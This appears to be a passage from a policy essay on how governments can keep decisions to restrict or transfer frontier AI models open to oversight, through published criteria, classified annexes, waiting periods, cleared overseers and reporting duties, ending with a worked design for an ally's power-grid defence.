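A government can publish its criteria and keep individual decisions confidential. The American rule on H200 chips, for example, had public conditions but unnamed buyers. Published criteria let applicants judge their chances and give those who are refused a basis for contesting the decision. Keeping the criteria secret can also discourage participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that AI firms not briefed on the White House's testing framework would stay out of it because they knew too little about it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government should publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for evaluating one, and withhold only what would help an attacker. This approach fails when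 the criteria are so loose that any decision fits them, or when nobody outside the government can compare the decisions with the criteria.

Two governments can also sign a public agreement with a classified annex. American nuclear cooperation agreements come close to this, since their text is public and their risk assessment is partly classified. Congress puts most of the detail of intelligence spending in classified annexes to public laws. The danger is that the real bargain moves into the annex, as it did in the German–Soviet pact of 1939. It would be safer for the governments to disclose in the public text that an annex exists, name its subject, and provide that nothing in it can widen what the public part permits. Someone with clearance would then have to read both parts and publicly confirm that the annex stays within that limit.

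A government could be required to notify its legislature of a transfer and then wait before making it, as the United States does for large arms sales. The wait gives opponents time to act, but presidents have avoided it by declaring emergencies and have vetoed attempts to block sales. The American procedure also treats all transfers alike, although a wait matters much more when nobody can undo the transfer. Access to a model on the developer's servers could begin on the day the legislature is notified, because the developer can end it within an hour, but the model's weights should not be transferred until the full period has passed.

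Cleared committees, inspectors general and technical evaluators see the secrets and report their conclusions. A transfer probably needs all three, because an evaluator can say what a model can do, an inspector general can check whether officials followed the rules, and a committee can cut a budget. Their usual weakness is that the government they are watching controls their jobs or their access. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general at once, and a judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate them. A new head of CAISI, the American testing body, started in April 2026 and was asked by the White House to resign within days, according to Hindustan Times. Officials later had the body take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish a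 summary of each assessment would make such interference harder. Evaluators from allied countries are harder for one government to silence, but it can shut them out, which Chatham House says weakens the evidence that countries would need in a shared crisis.

Release after a fixed delay suits information that becomes less dangerous over time. The Federal Reserve waits five years before publishing its transcripts, and the American government automatically declassifies many records after 25 years. Delays this long help historians more than voters, who can't punish officials who have long since left office. Software security uses shorter delays. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, generally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw and then publishes the details. This works because the countdown starts automatically and isn't controlled by the people the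 release would embarrass, whereas a government that releases its own secrets will be tempted to find exceptions.

Aggregate reports give totals without naming anyone. Britain publishes quarterly export-licence statistics by destination and type of goods, without the exporters' names. American technology companies went to court for the right to disclose how many secret surveillance orders they received, and in 2014 the government let them report the figures in broad bands, such as 0 to 999. Small totals can reveal too much, since "two approvals in Iceland" nearly identifies the recipients. Totals can also hide an important case, because a licence for a model's weights and a licence for a month's subscription each count as one. Freedom of information requests are a poor way to get such figures, because they cover only records that already exist. Protect Democracy could not have used one to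 make officials compile a count of trusted partners by country.

Expiry dates force a government to defend an arrangement again. Section 702, the American law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2012, 2018 and 2024, members used the deadline to demand information and changes, but Congress renewed the law each time, partly because few members wanted to be responsible for a gap in intelligence. If a hospital or grid operator depended on a model, there would be the same pressure to renew, and the operator would struggle to plan around a date when its defences might stop. The government should therefore decide whether to renew some months before the expiry date.

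### Companies and allies as watchdogs

Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, argues that technology companies, local governments and foreign allies can stand in for a public that can't see classified information, in addition to the usual congressional committees, courts and leakers. These outsiders have something the national government needs, such as data about an attack, control of a network or permission to use a base. To get it, officials have to show them some secrets, which the outsiders can then question without publishing them.

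Allies have several times restricted the intelligence they share because of how it might be used. Britain made its sharing of intelligence on detention operations in Iraq conditional on assurances of humane treatment. Germany refused to supply intelligence that would help the United States kill German nationals. Companies sometimes alert legislators to threats. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said he first learned of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns when a Microsoft representative mentioned them at a conference. Companies also have a commercial reason to demand accurate intelligence from the government, which reportedly asks some of them to include its findings in reports published under their own names (Deeks, 2020, *Can Tech Companies and Local Governments Mitigate Abuses of Government Secrecy?*).

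Deeks accepts that the government chooses what to show these outsiders and can stop sharing when it no longer needs them. A company may stay quiet to keep receiving early warnings, and an ally may do so to keep receiving intelligence. Allies also have little reason to press for publication. None of these outsiders has a duty to the American public, so Deeks is warier of letting them challenge policy than illegality or incompetence.

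AI developers are in a weaker position than the companies Deeks had in mind. The government needs their models and knowledge, but it now also influences when they may sell. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warns that an administration that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions from it. Axios noted that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again even after the June order ended.

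In 2026 the companies spoke publicly about a restriction their customers would notice, but not about one that only a foreign testing body would notice. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, it told the public that the government had asked for this, and its chief executive announced it on X as "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company complied but objected to making government approval of access "the long-term default". When reporters asked about the request to keep models from AISI, OpenAI declined to comment and Anthropic did not immediately reply, Business Standard reported, so confirmation came from a British official.

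Developers also have a reason to object when a government refuses a transfer, because they lose a sale, but not when it approves a dangerous one. Nvidia, for example, had no commercial interest in publicising which Chinese companies would get its chips. The recipient of a secret transfer has no reason to object either, since it gets what it wanted. The outsiders most likely to object to an approval are rival developers that missed the contract and allies that the government turned down, but they can object only if they learn of it.

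A legal duty to report would protect developers better than a right to speak. Deeks suggests that the sharing of information about cyber threats could be modeled on American money laundering rules, under which banks must file confidential reports on suspicious transactions within thirty days and can't be sued for doing so. A similar law for AI could require developers to tell a legislative committee about every government request to grant or withhold foreign access. An administration could hardly punish a company for a report the law required, although it might find another pretext.

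### Proposals made in 2026

The most developed proposal on relations between states comes from Woodward and Rogoyski. They advise dependent states to negotiate, alone or in groups, for standing assurances like those that governments use for energy and defence supplies. The assurances would have four parts:

- Published criteria for restricting access. Woodward and Rogoyski think an unexplained letter creates the most uncertainty possible and pushes users towards rival suppliers.
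- Advance consultation, so that an ally hears of a restriction before it takes effect. This resembles the Emirati request in July for a say in the process.
- Exemptions for allies. National cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders would keep their access even when the general public loses it. In June Washington did nearly the opposite, exempting a list of American institutions first.
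- Remedies, which could include notice, a transition period and a right to buy a fallback.

The remedies are the weakest part of Woodward and Rogoyski's argument, because they want enforceable guarantees but do not say who would enforce them against the United States. A court is unlikely to do so, so enforcement would depend on what the ally could withhold in return. Producers have a commercial reason to agree to guarantees. According to the National Law Review, President Macron told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit that an American off switch would also damage American AI companies. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the June order is a single case and may have been an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked. The request about AISI, which came a few weeks after they published, supports that expectation.

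The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. It wants these conditions to apply whatever legal authority the president uses, which is valuable because officials can now escape most oversight by choosing a letter or a "voluntary" request instead of a rule. It names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. But the proposal covers restrictions on models, so the conditions would not apply if a president secretly gave a model to a foreign government. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should carry the protections of American free-speech law, whether or not weights count as speech. American courts usually require a quick decision and prompt access to a judge when officials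 license speech. These requirements would help a developer that wanted to publish its weights, but not the people whom publication would endanger.

Other proposals concern what happens after a transfer. Representative Nate Moran has introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act that would cover developers based on their models' capabilities, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by LawAI, says voluntary reports by companies have proved insufficient and wants mandatory reports and a power to investigate serious incidents. Such reports would help outsiders learn whether a foreign recipient had misused a model, as long as the law covered use abroad.

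### Objections

Publishing some criteria helps people evade them, as officials often argue. If a rule covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer can stop just below that number. If a rule describes how the government detects front companies, smugglers will build better ones. But an electricity company that reads that it must accept inspections, and then accepts them, has done what the government wanted. Officials should publish a criterion if adapting to it makes an applicant safer. If adapting only makes the applicant look safer, they can publish the kind of thing they check and withhold the number or the method.

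Delay is a more serious problem when attackers are already using a flaw. If a jailbreak lets anyone use a model to attack hospitals, a government can't spend two weeks consulting its allies. It needs an emergency procedure that lets it act first and tell the committees within, say, two days. The emergency order could expire after fourteen days unless officials publish a general reason for extending it. Under such a rule, the eighteen-day order against Anthropic would have needed one extension, with a published reason. Governments will sometimes claim emergencies that don't exist, and a short expiry date limits what they gain by doing so.

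Cleared overseers may also come to see things as the agencies do. They depend on the agencies for information, they can't discuss the work with friends who might disagree, and some hope for a job there later. Deeks raises a similar worry about technology company officials who used to work in intelligence. Government lawyers provide some check, and *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson* suggests that they are part of the reason states don't seem to use secret agreements to hide violations of existing commitments. But a government can overrule its own lawyers. Giving the opposition a seat, rotating the staff, and publishing how often the overseers objected all help. If the overseers approved all 200 proposed transfers, people could ask why, although the figure might only mean that officials had learned which proposals to drop.

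### A full design: a model for an ally's power grid

Suppose a producer state gives an ally a year's served access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Twelve companies that run the ally's power grid will use it to find flaws in their own systems and repair them. The two governments could handle the five parts of the transfer as follows:

| Part | What they publish | Who sees the rest in confidence | When the rest comes out | Why |
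|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | On the day access starts: the two governments, the kind of access, and that it is for defending infrastructure | Committees of both legislatures, at signing | The fact that it concerns the power grid: after the first repairs, or after six months at the latest | Neighbours can prepare, but attackers don't learn where to look first |
| Talks | Nothing | The producer's inspector general, who reads the agreed record and the officials' financial declarations | After ten years | Negotiators can compromise, and someone still looks for favours |
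| Terms | On the day access starts: permitted and forbidden uses, end date, notice before withdrawal, and the existence of an annex | Both committees and a technical evaluator read the annex, which lists sites, users and monitoring methods | When operators have replaced the listed systems, with a review every two years | Everyone can recognise a breach, but the annex would be a map for attackers |
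| Grounds | The criteria, before any ally applies; brief reasons on the day access starts | Both committees and the evaluator see the intelligence and the full test results | Fuller reasons after the repairs, or after eighteen months at the latest; intelligence sources stay secret for longer | Other allies can apply or object, and the flaws stay hidden while they are dangerous |
| Performance | Every six months: repairs completed, model versions used, and confirmed misuse | The evaluator samples the users' requests; the committees hear of a suspected breach within three days | Details of a breach: after the victims have repaired their systems | The public can see whether the transfer worked |

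The committees could extend the deadlines only if an opposition member agreed. The published terms would also require a new assessment before the developer moved the ally to a more capable version. The six-monthly reports would count repairs but omit the number of open flaws, since attackers would want that number. The evaluator would do the sampling on the ally's premises so that no other country had a list of weak points in the ally's grid.

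The ten-year delay in releasing the record of the talks is a compromise. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that people speak differently in a meeting even when the record won't be released for five years. Ten years is too late to punish anyone, so the inspector general has to read the record at the start.

Suppose in the fourth month the developer notices one of the ally's accounts probing a neighbouring country's substations. It suspends the account that day. The evaluator checks the requests, the committees learn of the incident within three days, and the producer tells the neighbour which systems to repair. The neighbour's complaint would carry some weight because the published terms forbid what the ally did. If the terms were secret, the producer would have to either reveal them or let the neighbour think the producer had permitted the probing.

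#### If the recipient is a rival

A producer would usually do better to send a rival the repairs and keep the model to itself. If it decides to give the rival access anyway, the talks would be handled in much the same way. The main difference is that the two governments may also want to keep the talks themselves secret until they settle the terms, because both will face audiences that expect them to be tough.

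If the recipient is a rival, the terms need to be public earlier, perhaps thirty days before access starts, so that the producer's legislature and allies can object. A mistake would do more harm than it would with an ally, because a rival can learn a lot from a model before anyone cuts off its access. The rival will also read the annex, so the annex can't contain the producer's monitoring methods or anything else the producer wants to hide from it. The rival won't list its power stations there either, so the model might instead examine copies of the grid's software in a closed test system with no connection to the grid.

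The producer should explain its reasons more fully in public, because it is departing from the criteria it applies to everyone else. But it should share its intelligence about the rival's weaknesses only with its own committee.

Checking performance changes most, because neither side will accept the other's evaluator or records. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in a much larger scheme for the United States and China, described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concluded that each party must be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction, and accepted that this risks leaking sensitive information. In the grid case, the producer can read every request the rival sends, so it gets good evidence of misuse but also learns which flaws the rival has found. Knowing this, the rival will probably submit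 only software it cares little about.

#### If the transfer is of weights

Suppose the ally instead receives a copy of the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish weights. Giving them to one government is less drastic, but the producer still can't take them back, so scrutiny can change the decision only if it happens before the transfer.

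Both governments would announce the transfer and publish its terms before delivery, and the producer's legislature would have a waiting period in which to stop it. The governments would keep the delivery date and storage site secret to guard against theft. The terms would forbid copying the model and set rules for storing it and later destroying it, because an end date and a promise of notice before withdrawal would mean little. The published reasons would have to explain why served access was not enough. Before delivery, the evaluator would also need to assess what a thief could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

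The talks could stay secret for the same ten years. The date for releasing the rest could no longer depend on the repair of the grid, because the copy would stay dangerous until freely available models could do the same things. The six-monthly reports would have to continue until then, even if the ally had finished its repairs years before. The reports could cover whether inspectors found the model where it should be and how many people had access to it, but they could not establish that no other copy existed.
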